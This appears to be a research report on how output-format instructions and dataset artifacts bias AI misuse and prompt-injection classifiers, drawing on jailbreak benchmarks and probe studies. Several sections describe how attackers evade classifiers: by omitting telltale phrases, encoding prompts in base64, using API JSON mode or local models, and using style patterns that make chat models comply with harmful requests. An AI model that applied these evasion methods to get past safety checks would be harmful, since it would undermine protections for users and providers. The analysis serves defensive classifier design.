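At a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the phrase raises the odds of harm from 1:9,999 to 2:9,999, a probability of about 2 in 10,000. The phrase is evidence of harm, but about 9,998 of every 10,000 requests that contain it are still harmless. The phrase is missing from 60% of harmful requests and 80% of harmless ones, so its absence has a likelihood ratio of 0.75 and lowers the probability of harm to about 0.75 in 10,000.

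Malware like LAMEHUG can't make format instructions strong evidence of misuse, because legitimate software uses them so often. About 40% of the open-source prompt templates that Mao and colleagues analysed specified a format or style. If live software traffic is similar, malicious requests from software could be at most about 2.5 times as likely as legitimate ones to specify a format, even if every malicious request did. A narrower instruction could be stronger evidence. If one in six legitimate templates ruled out any additional text, which is a rough guess from the same study, the limit would be 6 times. That would still raise a misuse base rate of 1 in 10,000 only to about 6 in 10,000.

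A classifier learns the ratio in its training data, which may be very different. Suppose the phrase appears in 30% of the harmful training examples and 5% of the harmless ones, a ratio of 6. A simple model that treats the phrase as independent of the content, once the label is known, adds up the evidence as

log-odds of harm = b + c + w

where b reflects the base rate, c the content and w the phrase. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so adding log-odds is the same as multiplying odds. When the phrase is present, w should be ln 2, or about 0.69, but the model uses ln 6, about 1.79. The difference is ln 3, about 1.1, so the model triples the odds of harm for every request with the phrase. Requests without the phrase are hardly affected, because the training ratio for its absence is 0.74, close to the correct 0.75.

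Most of this error comes from the harmless examples, which contain the phrase a quarter as often as harmless live traffic does. The harmful examples also contain it too rarely, which offsets part of the error. A neural network may not combine evidence this simply, so it may rely on the phrase more or less than the calculation suggests.

Developers often train on a much larger share of harmful examples than live traffic contains, then correct the intercept, b, for the real base rate. If half of the training examples are harmful but only 1 in 10,000 live requests is, the correction subtracts about 9.2 from every score. This is enough when training data and live traffic differ only in their share of harmful requests. But here they also differ in how common the phrase is within each class, and subtracting the same number from every score does not remove the extra 1.1.

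The correction also can't fix the order of the scores. Suppose request A's content multiplies the odds of harm by 1,000, request B's content multiplies them by 3,000, and only A contains the phrase.

| | Request A, with the phrase | Request B, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Factor from content | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Correct probability of harm | 16.7% | 18.4% |
| Model's probability, with b corrected | 37.5% | 18.1% |

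B is slightly more likely to be harmful, but the model gives A about twice the probability it gives B. Any single threshold that flags B also flags A, and some flag only A.

### Harmful content, harmful intent and automated use

The correct ratio also depends on what the label "harmful" records. A developer may want to detect harmful content (the answer would help someone do harm, regardless of who asked) or harmful intent (this requester plans to do harm), but the label can end up recording automated use (a program sent the request). The same request often gets different labels under these three definitions.

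| Request | Harmful content | Harmful intent | Automated use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person asks for help stealing bank passwords | Yes | Yes | No |
| A shop's program asks a model to sort emails | No | No | Yes |
| HONESTCUE asks for a program that fetches and opens a file | Not by itself | Yes | Yes |
| LAMEHUG asks for commands that copy documents | Debatable | Yes | Yes |

For harmful content, a format instruction matters only if it changes what the model provides. For example, "output only the code" can turn a question about malware into a request for a working program.

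A format instruction is indirect evidence of harmful intent, and its value depends on how attackers and other users behave. The text of a request often doesn't show whether the user intends harm. For example, Google Threat Intelligence Group observed a hacker linked to China who got help from Gemini by claiming to be in a capture-the-flag competition, where people practise hacking. The group noted that the same questions would have been benign from a real contestant.

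Format instructions are most informative about automated use, since the main reason to ask for bare JSON is that a program will read it. A classifier trained with prompts from malware as the harmful examples and ordinary chats as the harmless ones could therefore appear to recognise harm when it has only learned to recognise prompts sent by software.

Sometimes the automated use is itself the abuse, as in model extraction (also called distillation), where someone collects a model's answers in bulk to train another model on them. Google Threat Intelligence Group described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning, which users normally see only in summary. One instruction required the "thinking content" to be in the same language as the user's input. This is a format instruction, and it fits the group's conclusion that the campaign was trying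 to copy Gemini's reasoning ability in languages other than English. Google's systems recognised the campaign in real time, but the group did not explain which signals the systems used.

An unusual format instruction could be much stronger evidence of misuse than "return only JSON", because few other users would write it. If it appeared in 40% of harmful requests and 1 in 100,000 harmless ones, the likelihood ratio would be 40,000, enough to raise the probability of misuse from a base rate of 1 in 10,000 to 80%. But it would identify only one campaign, and only until the people behind it changed the wording. Each question in an extraction campaign may also be harmless on its own, so Google Threat Intelligence Group advises companies that offer models to monitor API access for patterns of extraction. Such a pattern still wouldn't prove misuse, since Google sells distillation services and objects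 only to distillation without permission.

### What format adds to other evidence

Operators often have more information than the text of one request. They may also have the account's history and its call pattern, meaning the number, speed and similarity of its requests. A format instruction then adds evidence of misuse only if it is more common in harmful requests than in harmless ones with similar content, history and call pattern. It may not be, even if its overall likelihood ratio is 2.

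Suppose that the phrase appears in 80% of requests from software and 5% of requests typed by people, whether or not they are harmful, and that software sends about 47% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones. The phrase then appears in 40% of harmful requests and 20% of harmless ones, as before. But within each group, software or typed, its ratio is 1, so an operator who already knows whether a program sent the request learns nothing more from the phrase. Knowing that a program sent the request is also slightly stronger evidence of harm than the phrase, with a ratio of about 2.3 compared with 2.

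Call patterns can reveal much more about misuse than a format instruction can. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw the hacking group APT45 send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known software vulnerabilities and test ways to exploit them. The combination of subject and repetition is much more suspicious than a request for a particular format.

But attackers can hide these signals too. The same edition describes tools that combine many accounts behind one access point, and others that register new accounts automatically. An attacker's requests may then come from many accounts that each have little history, or be mixed with other people's traffic. A request's format could regain some value as evidence in these cases, though the group instead recommends using network data that reveals the use of such access points.

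Format may also become less informative as attackers adopt agents, which are language models that carry out tasks by calling other software. The November edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that attackers increasingly use frameworks in which several agents work autonomously. Legitimate agents also need structured messages, so the likelihood ratio of a general format instruction will probably move closer to 1 as attackers and legitimate users both rely more on agents.

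### False alarms for developers and evasion by attackers

One objection to using format as evidence is that the false alarms affect developers. In *Support Structure outputs in @forge/llm?*, a post on a forum for Atlassian app developers, AndreasEbert explained that an app's code could process only a specific JSON format. Atlassian's tool could not enforce that format, so the developers had to put the rule in the prompt and hope that the model followed it. In the example with a ratio of 2, about 5,000 harmless requests contain the phrase for every harmful one that does.

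A defender of the classifier can reply that any useful feature makes false alarms more likely for the harmless people who share it. Ignoring a feature with a real ratio of 2 would mean missing more attacks or raising more false alarms elsewhere. This is a good reason to give the phrase a weight of ln 2, at least if the operator has no better evidence of who is calling, but it doesn't justify the extra ln 3. With the correct weights, a request with the phrase reaches the threshold on content evidence 2.7 times weaker than a request without it would need, and the weights from the training data raise that factor to 8.1. The response to a flag also matters, since a developer loses less from a human review than from a blocked request.

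The security objection is that attackers can leave the phrase out. A few lines of code can extract commands from a chatty reply, so malware can get clean output without asking for it. Attackers can also set the format outside the prompt. PROMPTSPY, for example, calls Gemini in "JSON Mode", an API setting. LAMEHUG's prompts were encoded in base64, which hides words from a simple text search but which the model could still interpret, according to Wiz. PromptLock, a ransomware program that turned out to be an academic project, used a model on the local machine, where no provider's classifier could check its requests.

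Attackers don't always take easy precautions. PROMPTFLUX and LAMEHUG had their prompts written into the programs, so changing a phrase would probably have required a new version of the malware. Weak evidence that catches careless attackers can still be worth using, but a classifier that overweights the phrase gives careful attackers too large an advantage for deleting it. The deletion reduces the odds of harm that the classifier assigns by a factor of 8.1, when the live data would justify a factor of only 2.7.

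## How collections of harmful and harmless requests come to differ in form

Developers choose where to get harmful requests and where to get harmless ones, and requests from different sources differ in wording, including how often they contain phrases such as "return only JSON". Developers rarely choose that frequency deliberately, so a link between format and label is mostly a by-product of their choice of sources.

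### Harmful requests written to order

Companies rarely publish the harmful requests they receive, so researchers usually write their own or have a language model write them. For *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 summarize the usage policies of four AI companies. Several of them then used the summary to write 510 "behaviors", tasks that most people would not want a public model to perform. Someone working from a list of forbidden activities starts with the harm and names it, so the requests tend to be commands that state their purpose openly. Two hundred of the behaviors have no surrounding context, and another hundred come with context, such as a voter's personal details in a numbered list. If a developer's harmless examples contain nothing similar, a numbered list of details also becomes a sign of harm.

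Wording also carries over from one collection to the next. Mazeika and colleagues modelled the 200 requests without context on older collections, including AdvBench. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) introduced AdvBench, a set of about 500 harmful instructions, to test attacks on chatbots. Zou, Wang and colleagues wrote 50 of the instructions by hand and had an uncensored language model produce more in batches of ten, each from a prompt with five examples. The model was always continuing a short list of similar sentences, so if three of the five examples began with "Write a tutorial on", many of the next ten probably did too.

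Some researchers who study jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety rules, use fixed templates to compare many kinds of jailbreak on the same requests. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* (2024) put each of 300 harmful requests into 36 forms, which made 10,800 prompts. One form demands an answer only in JSON, so 300 prompts, or 2.8%, contain that demand. This share depends on the number of forms, not on how often attackers want JSON. If a developer combined these prompts with a chat log in which 0.5% of requests asked for JSON only, the instruction would be more than five times as common among the harmful prompts as in the log.

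Jiang, Rao and colleagues (*WildTeaming at Scale*, 2024) combined several of these methods to build WildJailbreak, a collection of 262,000 requests with answers. GPT-4 wrote about 50,000 direct harmful requests, guided by five examples for each of 13 risk categories. Language models then rewrote these as jailbreaks, using two to seven tactics for each that the team had extracted from real chat logs. The team deleted direct requests that overlapped too much and thinned out jailbreaks with very common openings, such as "Imagine" and "You are a".

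### Near-copies

In *Intent Laundering*, Golchin and Wetter (2026) measured how repetitive AdvBench and HarmBench are. They listed the 40 most common words, two-word phrases and three-word phrases in the two datasets combined. Many had openly negative or sensitive connotations, either by themselves ("commit identity theft") or in the context of a harmful request ("without getting caught"). Golchin and Wetter argue that even unskilled attackers rarely write like this. They also count "step-by-step instructions" among the overused phrases, though it is close to an output-format instruction and would be just as natural in a request for help with a bookshelf.

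Golchin and Wetter scored the similarity of every pair of requests within each dataset. At a threshold of 0.95, more than 45% of AdvBench's requests were near-identical to another one, and at 0.99 more than 11% were. At 0.85, only about 11% of its requests were unique, compared with nearly 94% in a sample of the same size from GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. HarmBench was much less repetitive, with 16% duplicates at 0.85, against 3.5% in its own GSM8K sample. The comparison may exaggerate the gap somewhat, because maths problems contain many names and numbers that make them differ, while AdvBench's instructions are short single sentences. Golchin and Wetter also found that models which refused nearly all of these requests complied with most of them once the trigger phrases were removed.

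Near-copies strengthen the link between format and label because each copy repeats the form of the original. If a dataset contains forty near-copies of one harmful request for "step-by-step instructions", the phrase appears forty times with the label "harmful", even though all the copies come from a single request. Copies also make the problem harder to notice, because a random split puts some of them in the training set and some in the test set, and a classifier that has memorised the wording will do well on both.

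Pooling many datasets doesn't necessarily remove differences in form between harmful and harmless requests. In *SoK*, Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025) assembled JailbreakDB, which contains 445,752 jailbreak prompts from 48 sources and 1,094,122 harmless prompts from 14. Two of the 48 sources supply 58% of the jailbreak prompts, and a single source supplies 45% of the harmless ones, so a few sources largely determine the form of each class. Prompt length also varies between sources: the average WildJailbreak prompt is about nine times as long as the average AdvBench prompt, and in another jailbreak source the average is more than 80 times as long. Hong and colleagues recommend sampling jailbreak prompts as evenly as possible across sources when testing defences, and reporting results for each source separately.

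### Harmless requests from somewhere else

Harmless requests are easy to find, so developers usually take them from existing collections. Some use instruction-tuning sets, which were made to teach models to follow instructions. Alpaca has about 52,000 instructions with answers, written by an OpenAI model, and Dolly has about 15,000, written by employees of the software company Databricks. Others use chat logs such as WildChat, a set of a million conversations. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) collected them by giving the public free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to keep the transcripts.

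An instruction dataset consists mostly of complete, tidy tasks, while a chat log also contains greetings, pasted text and follow-up questions. Neither was designed to represent requests from working software, which Mao and colleagues found often specify a format. If a developer takes harmless examples from a chat log, the share that specify a format will probably be much smaller than it is among requests from working software.

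The form of a chat log can also change over time. A later release of WildChat runs to July 2025, but *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), a study of how people's use of chatbots develops, includes only the conversations before September 2024. The later data contain huge spikes in daily conversations and much activity that isn't conversational. If programs produced that activity, two developers who both say they used WildChat, but used data from different periods, could have very different shares of format instructions in their harmless class.

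The IBM detector described in *MoJE* (Cornacchia, Zizzo and colleagues, 2024), built from seven datasets, shows how much harmful and harmless requests can differ in form.

| Source | Requests | Label |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench instructions | 512 | Harmful |
| AdvBench instructions with an attack suffix added | 512 | Harmful |
| A game in which players try to get a secret password from a chatbot | 1,000 | Harmful |
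| Jailbreak prompts from public websites and datasets | 666 | Harmful |
| Alpaca | 52,002 | Harmless |
| Users' messages from conversations with GPT-4 | 6,994 | Harmless |
| A curated list of prompts for ChatGPT | 152 | Harmless |

Each source has only one label, so the source determines the label, as with the gene labels that each came from a single study. Alpaca makes up 88% of the harmless class, and AdvBench's instructions appear twice among the harmful examples. Cornacchia and colleagues considered form when they chose the list of ChatGPT prompts, because it contains harmless role-play, which is also common in jailbreaks. But the list contributes only 152 of about 59,000 examples, so it can have had little influence on the harmless class's form.

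Filtering also changes the form of the harmless class. *Gradient Cuff* (2024), which presents a method for detecting jailbreaks, took harmless queries from the logs of a site where people compare chatbots. It removed queries that the site's operators had flagged as toxic, those that were not instructions, and very short ones. Keeping only instructions was sensible because the harmful examples were all instructions, and a detector could otherwise have learned to tell commands from conversation. The toxicity filter is riskier, because if it wrongly flags some harmless requests for their format, the harmless class loses them and a classifier trained on the remaining data may learn the same mistake.

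### Harmless requests built to resemble harmful ones

Some researchers write harmless requests to match the harmful ones. *JailbreakBench* (2024) has 100 harmful behaviors, each with a harmless partner on the same topic, so that a system which only detects suspicious keywords will do badly. One harmful request is for the business model of a fake charity, and its partner is for a description of businesses that have misused donations. The first answer would be a plan and the second a description, so pairs like this can expose a reliance on keywords but don't control for form.

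WildJailbreak uses the same idea on a much larger scale. It has equal numbers of direct harmful and direct harmless requests. GPT-4 wrote the harmless ones to resemble unsafe requests in vocabulary or to discuss sensitive subjects innocently. Jiang and colleagues published the 25 most common three-word phrases in each part of the collection. The frequency of the last phrase on each list is an upper limit for any phrase missing from that list.

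| Phrase | Direct harmful requests | Direct harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| "how can i" | at most 415 | 7,466 |
| "on how to" | 3,279 | 1,130 |
| "a list of" | 1,165 | at most 478 |
| "instructions on how" | 684 | at most 478 |

At least 94% of occurrences of "how can I" are in harmless requests, and at least 70% of occurrences of "a list of" are in harmful ones. The harmless requests are often questions, while the harmful ones more often ask for a product such as a list, a guide or a blog post. A classifier trained on these requests could learn to treat requests for lists as suspicious, even though the collection's creators tried harder than most to prevent this kind of error.

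The jailbreak parts of WildJailbreak are better matched, because the team rewrote harmless requests with the same tactics and language models as harmful ones. The phrase "you are a", typical of role-play, appears 15,371 times in the harmful jailbreaks and 17,159 times in the harmless ones. Some differences remain. For example, "to create a" appears 10,341 times in the harmful part and 4,446 times in the harmless part, although the harmless part is only slightly smaller.

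### The direction of the effect

A model should be more likely to treat a request as harmful if the request's format is more common among harmful training examples than harmless ones, and less likely if the reverse is true. Two sets of experiments on chat models found effects in these opposite directions, but they measured how often the models refused requests, not whether a classifier detected harm.

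Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025), in *When Style Breaks Safety*, used GPT-4o to split harmful queries from seven benchmarks, including AdvBench and HarmBench, into a style pattern and a core intent. In "create a list of chemical warfare agents", the style pattern is "create a list of" and the intent is "chemical warfare agents". They instructed GPT-4o to use only words from the original query. After discarding the 4% of queries from which it removed nothing, they had 2,134 queries, each in a full version and an intent-only version. Of the 36 models they tested, 32 complied more often with the full queries than with the intents alone. One Mistral model, for example, refused "chemical warfare agents" but complied when asked for a list of them.

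Removing the style pattern can also change what is requested, which may explain some of the difference. GPT-4o reduced one request, for a script to exploit software vulnerabilities, to "Exploit vulnerabilities in a software or operating system." The short version omits the script, and a model may fail to give a harmful answer only because the request doesn't specify what to produce. "Style pattern" is also a much broader category than output-format instruction, since it includes ordinary openings such as "How can I".

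In a smaller, controlled test, Xiao and colleagues added six styles to 50 harmful intents. On average, asking for a list raised the compliance rate by 1.5 percentage points, asking for code by 3.5, and asking for Shakespearean English by 28.7. Lists and code, the two styles closest to ordinary output-format instructions, had the smallest effects, which suggests that a phrase like "return only JSON" might not help an attacker much against a typical chat model.

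Xiao and colleagues attribute the effect to instruction tuning, during which models see many style patterns attached to harmless requests. They checked this on the OLMo models, whose training data are public. Style patterns that helped harmful queries succeed shared more two-word phrases with the training data than patterns in queries that still failed. Stronger support comes from an experiment in which they fine-tuned a Llama model on 1,000 harmless instructions in one style, then tested it on harmful requests in several styles. Compliance rose sharply when the styles matched, but much less if the training data also included many instructions without the style.

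Their remedy, SafeStyle, supplements the fine-tuning data with a small number of harmful requests paired with refusals, written in the same style as the harmless instructions. They tested it by fine-tuning models on 10,000 harmless instructions in one style. The table shows the resulting change, in percentage points, in how often a Llama model complied with harmful requests in that style.

| Style | No safety examples | Ordinary safety examples | Safety examples in the same style |
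|---|---|---|---|
| List | +28.0 | −3.2 | −3.6 |
| Code | +36.0 | −1.7 | −8.4 |
| Legal document | +56.7 | +9.6 | −8.6 |
| Poem | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |

The results in the last column required only 50 safety examples. Matching the style mattered a great deal for poems and legal documents but hardly at all for lists, where ordinary safety examples worked almost as well. Alpaca and Dolly contain many styles, so GPT-4o worked some of their common phrases into the 50 examples. This also did better than ordinary safety examples, though by no more than about 6 points. A classifier developer could similarly add harmful examples in formats typical of the harmless class, which is the reverse of adding matched negatives.

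Jiang and colleagues produced the opposite effect with WildJailbreak. They trained a model on 300,000 general instructions together with different parts of the collection, then tested it on harmless requests that looked like jailbreaks. The model refused 1.6% of these requests after training on all four parts, but 54.4% after training on only the harmful parts. The form of the jailbreaks must have caused most of this increase, because the model refused only 2.0% after training on the direct harmful requests alone. The 300,000 general instructions did not prevent the problem, presumably because few of them looked like jailbreaks. Even a large number of harmless examples won't stop a model from refusing harmless requests in a particular format unless some of the examples have that format.

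The direction of a format's effect therefore depends on which class had the format in training, and the same words can be associated with harm in one dataset and harmlessness in another. "A list of" is associated with harm in WildJailbreak's direct requests, but Xiao and colleagues found that harmless instructions in list form made a model more likely to comply.

One of these effects could cause the other, through the kind of selection that Veitch and colleagues describe. When Jiang and colleagues collected real jailbreaks from chat logs, they kept only those that got a harmful answer from a lightly safety-trained model. If asking for a list makes such a model more likely to answer, this filter would keep a larger share of the jailbreaks that ask for one, and a classifier trained on them could learn to treat a request for a list as a sign of misuse.

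### Measuring the difference

Nobody appears to have published counts of output-format instructions in the harmful and harmless parts of safety datasets, although such counts may exist. The closest work is by Jiang and colleagues, who read about 200 real jailbreak prompts and identified tactics that include fixed output templates and wrapping a request in JSON or CSV. This confirms that harmful requests sometimes contain format instructions, but not that harmless ones contain fewer.

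A developer can count the instructions in a particular training set, though searching for a word such as "JSON" isn't enough. One of the harmless queries in *Gradient Cuff* asks for Python code that finds certain entries in a JSON file. JSON is part of the task there, and the answer should be in Python. Suppose that after sorting out such cases, the developer has these counts for a format cue:

| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests |
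|---|---|---|
| With the cue | 300 | 50 |
| Without the cue | 700 | 950 |

Of the 350 requests with the cue, 300 (86%) are harmful. This percentage depends on the ratio of harmful to harmless requests. If there were 10,000 harmless requests instead of 1,000, and 5% of them still had the cue, only 37.5% of the requests with the cue would be harmful, even though the sources would differ in form just as much.

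The odds ratio avoids this problem. It divides the odds of harm with the cue by the odds of harm without it:

(300 / 50) / (700 / 950) ≈ 8.1

An odds ratio of 1 means no association, and a value below 1 means that the cue is more typical of harmless requests. The odds ratio here would still be 8.1 with ten times as many harmless requests, provided the same share of them contained the cue. It is larger than the likelihood ratio, which is 6 for these counts, because it also reflects the evidence of harmlessness when the cue is absent.

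Near-copies make the result less certain. If all 2,000 requests were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio would run from about 5.9 to 11.2. If the 1,000 harmful requests were instead 100 different ones with ten copies each, the interval would run from about 4.9 to 13.6. The association would still be clear, but a weaker one could easily come from a single template copied many times.

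Odds ratios are less useful for ranking thousands of phrases, because very rare ones come out on top. A phrase that appears in ten harmful requests and no harmless ones has an infinite odds ratio, yet it can affect very few decisions. Local mutual information corrects for this by weighting the strength of an association by how common it is:

LMI(cue, harmful) = p(cue, harmful) · log₂ [ p(harmful | cue) / p(harmful) ]

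Here p(cue, harmful) is the share of all requests that are harmful and contain the cue, 300 out of 2,000, or 0.15. The probability of harm is 0.857 with the cue and 0.5 overall. The logarithm of their ratio is about 0.78, and multiplying it by 0.15 gives a score of about 0.117 bits. For the rare phrase, the logarithm is larger, at 1, but the phrase appears in only 0.5% of requests, so its score is 0.005. If a developer sorts all phrases by this score, the phrases most useful to a classifier come first.

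The ranking does not separate form from content. "Without getting caught" and "step-by-step instructions" might both score highly in AdvBench, so a person has to decide which of them a classifier should ignore. The calculation also needs a list of candidate phrases, although automated methods can search for cues that nobody thought to include.

Several weak cues can together reveal a lot about the label even if none of them stands out. To measure their combined effect, a developer can train a format-only baseline, a classifier that receives nothing but features of form. These could include the length of the request, whether it is a question or a command, and whether it contains a schema, a length limit, delimiters, a ban on explanation or an instruction to output only one thing. The names of the fields in a schema should be left out, since a name like "password" reveals the subject. The logic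 is the same as when Gururangan and colleagues gave a classifier only the second of two sentences. If a classifier can predict harm without any information about what the requester wants, the dataset offers a shortcut. (A related test is to train a classifier to identify which dataset a request came from.)

In the example, a baseline with the cue as its only feature would label a request harmful whenever the cue was present. It would correctly label 300 harmful requests and 950 harmless ones, so its accuracy would be 62.5%, compared with 50% for guessing. Overall accuracy does not show that the baseline would flag every harmless request with the cue and no other harmless request. The developer should therefore also look at the results for requests with and without each format. Near-copies should be kept on the same side of the split between training and test data.

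A baseline score close to 50% is reassuring only about the features the baseline was given. If a developer left out numbered lists, the score would not show whether they are more common in harmful or harmless requests. A high score, like a count, describes the dataset but does not show how a classifier trained on it uses those features.

The IBM detector comes close to such a baseline, since it only counts individual words and punctuation marks and ignores their order. Cornacchia and colleagues report that it can detect 90% of attacks without compromising harmless prompts. But its word counts reflect the subject of a request as well as its form, so the result doesn't show how well a classifier could do on the same seven datasets using format alone.

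## What classifiers of user requests have been shown to rely on

Researchers have mostly found shortcuts in misuse classifiers by noticing that a classifier does badly on unfamiliar datasets and then looking for the cue it relied on, which may be a word, a sentence pattern or a dataset artifact. The main studies did not isolate output-format instructions, so some of their results apply to those instructions only by analogy.

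### Results on unseen datasets

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on the activations of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models with between 4 and 72 billion parameters. Each probe read the activation at the last token of a request. When the training and test examples came from the same pair of datasets, one harmful and one harmless, the probes were more than 98% accurate. The team then trained probes on Alpaca's harmless instructions and one of two harmful datasets, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested them on other datasets. These probes caught between 0% and 30.5% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and between 0.4% and 43.4% of those in AdvBench. They correctly labelled 79% to 95% of Dolly's harmless instructions.

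A score near 0% is far worse than guessing, so these probes were making a systematic error. One possible cause is sentence type. ForbiddenQuestions presumably consists mostly of questions, while Alpaca consists mostly of commands. A probe can separate the two by sentence type without learning anything about harm, and it will then accept the harmful commands in HarmBench. Consistent with this, the probes trained on ForbiddenQuestions caught the least, at most 7.5% of HarmBench, but Wang and colleagues did not test the explanation. They also report accuracy at a single threshold, so the probes may have ranked harmful requests above harmless ones more often than the figures suggest.

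The language models themselves did much better. When Wang and colleagues simply asked one model from each family whether a request was harmful, it was right at least 96.5% of the time on each of four datasets, including HarmBench. The activations presumably contained the relevant information, and the probes had learned something else. (AdvBench and HarmBench are well known, so the models may also have seen them in training.)

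Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, gave probes much more varied training data. The collection had 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets and included harmful requests, jailbreaks, ordinary instructions, emails and prompt injections, in which an attacker's text tries to override a model's instructions. Fomin tested the probes with leave-one-dataset-out evaluation (LODO). A researcher with K datasets trains K classifiers, each on all the datasets except one, and tests each classifier on the dataset it has not seen:

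LODO_i = performance on dataset i of a classifier trained on all the others

Ordinary cross-validation splits the pooled examples at random, so each dataset appears in both training and testing. A probe on Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 when tested on datasets left out of training. Across four models, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

Six of the datasets had official test sets, so accuracy can be compared on each one. The two columns use different samples from each dataset, so small differences mean little.

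| Dataset | Contents | Accuracy with the dataset in training | Accuracy with it left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a secret password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | Attacks and harmless prompts | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | Attacks and harmless prompts | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | Ordinary emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | Attacks and harmless prompts | 97.9% | 96.7% |
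| Deepset | Attacks and harmless prompts | 80.2% | 77.7% |

Shortcuts are only one possible reason for these drops. Mosscap contains nearly all the password-extraction attempts in the collection, so leaving it out also removes a kind of attack. But every Mosscap prompt comes with the same system message about a secret password, which a probe could learn to recognise. The two explanations can't be separated with this evaluation. The AUROC of 0.912 also pools the scores of 17 probes (Fomin merged one small dataset into Mosscap). The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 depending on the dataset, so the scores may not be comparable, and part of the gap may come from pooling them.

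Leaving out one dataset can also be too lenient a test if a similar one stays in the training data. When Fomin left out both AdvBench and the similar HarmBench, accuracy on the two fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Developers who want to know how a classifier will perform on live traffic should therefore leave out related datasets together.

### Features that depend on one dataset

To find out what the probes had learned, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents each activation as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers can often work out what a feature responds to by reading the texts that activate it most. A classifier trained on these features identified a prompt's source dataset with 96.6% accuracy, compared with 5.6% for guessing. The information needed for a dataset shortcut was therefore easily available, but this result doesn't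 show whether the misuse probe used it.

Fomin's retention metric addresses that question by measuring how much a feature's weight depends on any one dataset. If w_j is the weight of feature j in a probe trained on all the datasets, and w_j^(−i) is its weight when dataset i is left out, then its retention is

r_j = min_i ( w_j^(−i) / w_j )

with the minimum taken over all the datasets. Suppose, for example, that a feature responds to the layout of emails and has a weight of −2.0, so it counts as a sign of harmlessness. If the weight shrinks to −0.3 when Enron is left out and barely changes otherwise, the retention is 0.15. A negative value means that the feature switched sides, from a sign of harmlessness to a sign of harm or the reverse.

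Fomin counted a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By this standard, 14 of the 50 most heavily weighted features (28%) were shortcuts for Llama-3.1-8B, and 22 of 50 (44%) for Gemma-3-27B. These shares depend heavily on the cut-off. For Llama, the share would be 14% at 0.3 and 56% at 0.7. Some of these shortcuts would have passed a simpler check of whether a feature is more active on attacks than on harmless prompts. One was much more active on attacks but kept only 3% of its weight without the Jayavibhav dataset.

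A feature can have low retention and still work well. Mosscap accounted for six of the shortcut features, and a feature that detects attempts to extract a password would lose weight without Mosscap even if it worked perfectly. Low retention shows that a feature's value depends on one dataset, but a person still has to judge whether that dependence is a problem.

Removing the 14 shortcut features from the Llama probe changed its AUROC by only 0.1 percentage points, because other features carried much the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that these features caused the gap between cross-validation and held-out performance.

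Seven standard corrections didn't close the gap either. They included reweighting datasets or classes, training the probe so that a second network could not identify the source, and deleting the directions in activation space that best identified it. Results on held-out datasets changed by between −1.75 and +0.7 percentage points. Fomin did not tune the corrections exhaustively, but there is good reason to expect little from such methods here, because 11 of the 17 datasets contain only attacks or only harmless text. Reweighting the Mosscap prompts, for example, doesn't add any harmless prompts in the same style for the probe to compare the attacks with.

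Deletion was the least successful correction. It raised accuracy on one set of email attacks by 21.4 points and lowered accuracy on InjecAgent, a set of attacks hidden in the output of software tools, by 34.4 points. About 9% of the length of the probe's weight vector lay along the deleted directions, compared with 0.4% for random ones. When the source determines the label, information about the source is also information about harm, so removing one also removes some of the other.

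### Trigger words

Li and Liu (2024), in *InjecGuard*, tested more specifically whether a single suspicious word can get a harmless request flagged. They studied prompt injection detection, which is a narrower task than misuse detection. They listed words that were much more common in attacks than in harmless prompts, such as "ignore", and had a language model write 339 harmless sentences containing one, two or three of them. People then checked that the sentences were harmless. The table shows the share of harmless text each system passed and the share of attacks it caught.

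| System | Ordinary harmless prompts passed | Harmless sentences with trigger words passed | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 26.8% | 0.9% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 34.1% | 5.3% | 91.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 86.2% | 56.6% | 48.6% |
| Lakera Guard | 90.9% | 87.6% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 95.2% | 99.7% | 28.3% |
| GPT-4o, as a judge | 90.8% | 86.7% | 79.1% |
| InjecGuard | 85.7% | 87.3% | 77.4% |

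PromptGuard did worst on sentences with trigger words, but it also flagged most ordinary harmless prompts, so its problem was much broader than trigger words. The evidence that ProtectAI v2 relies on trigger words is clearer, because it passed most ordinary prompts but only a little over half of the sentences with trigger words. It passed 76% of sentences with one trigger word and 46% of those with three. Subject matter may explain part of this difference, since the sentences with three trigger words more often concerned programming and other technical topics. About a quarter of all the sentences involved languages other than English.

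The training experiment is better evidence that the words mattered. Li and Liu ran every token in the vocabulary through their own trained detector, one at a time, and recorded which ones it flagged as attacks. They then added about 1,000 harmless sentences containing those tokens to the training data and retrained the detector from scratch. The share of trigger-word sentences it let through rose from 64.3% to 87.3%, and it caught slightly more attacks.

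Wang and colleagues found a similar weakness in their probes, which flagged between 40% and 80% of XSTest's harmless requests, such as one about killing a Python process. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that the AUROC of probes fell from 1.0 to below 0.10 after its researchers ablated the words the probes could use. This is strong evidence that the probes depended on vocabulary, but a score far below 0.5 also means that they still separated the two classes well and ranked them in reverse. The edited texts must therefore have contained other cues that pointed in the opposite direction.

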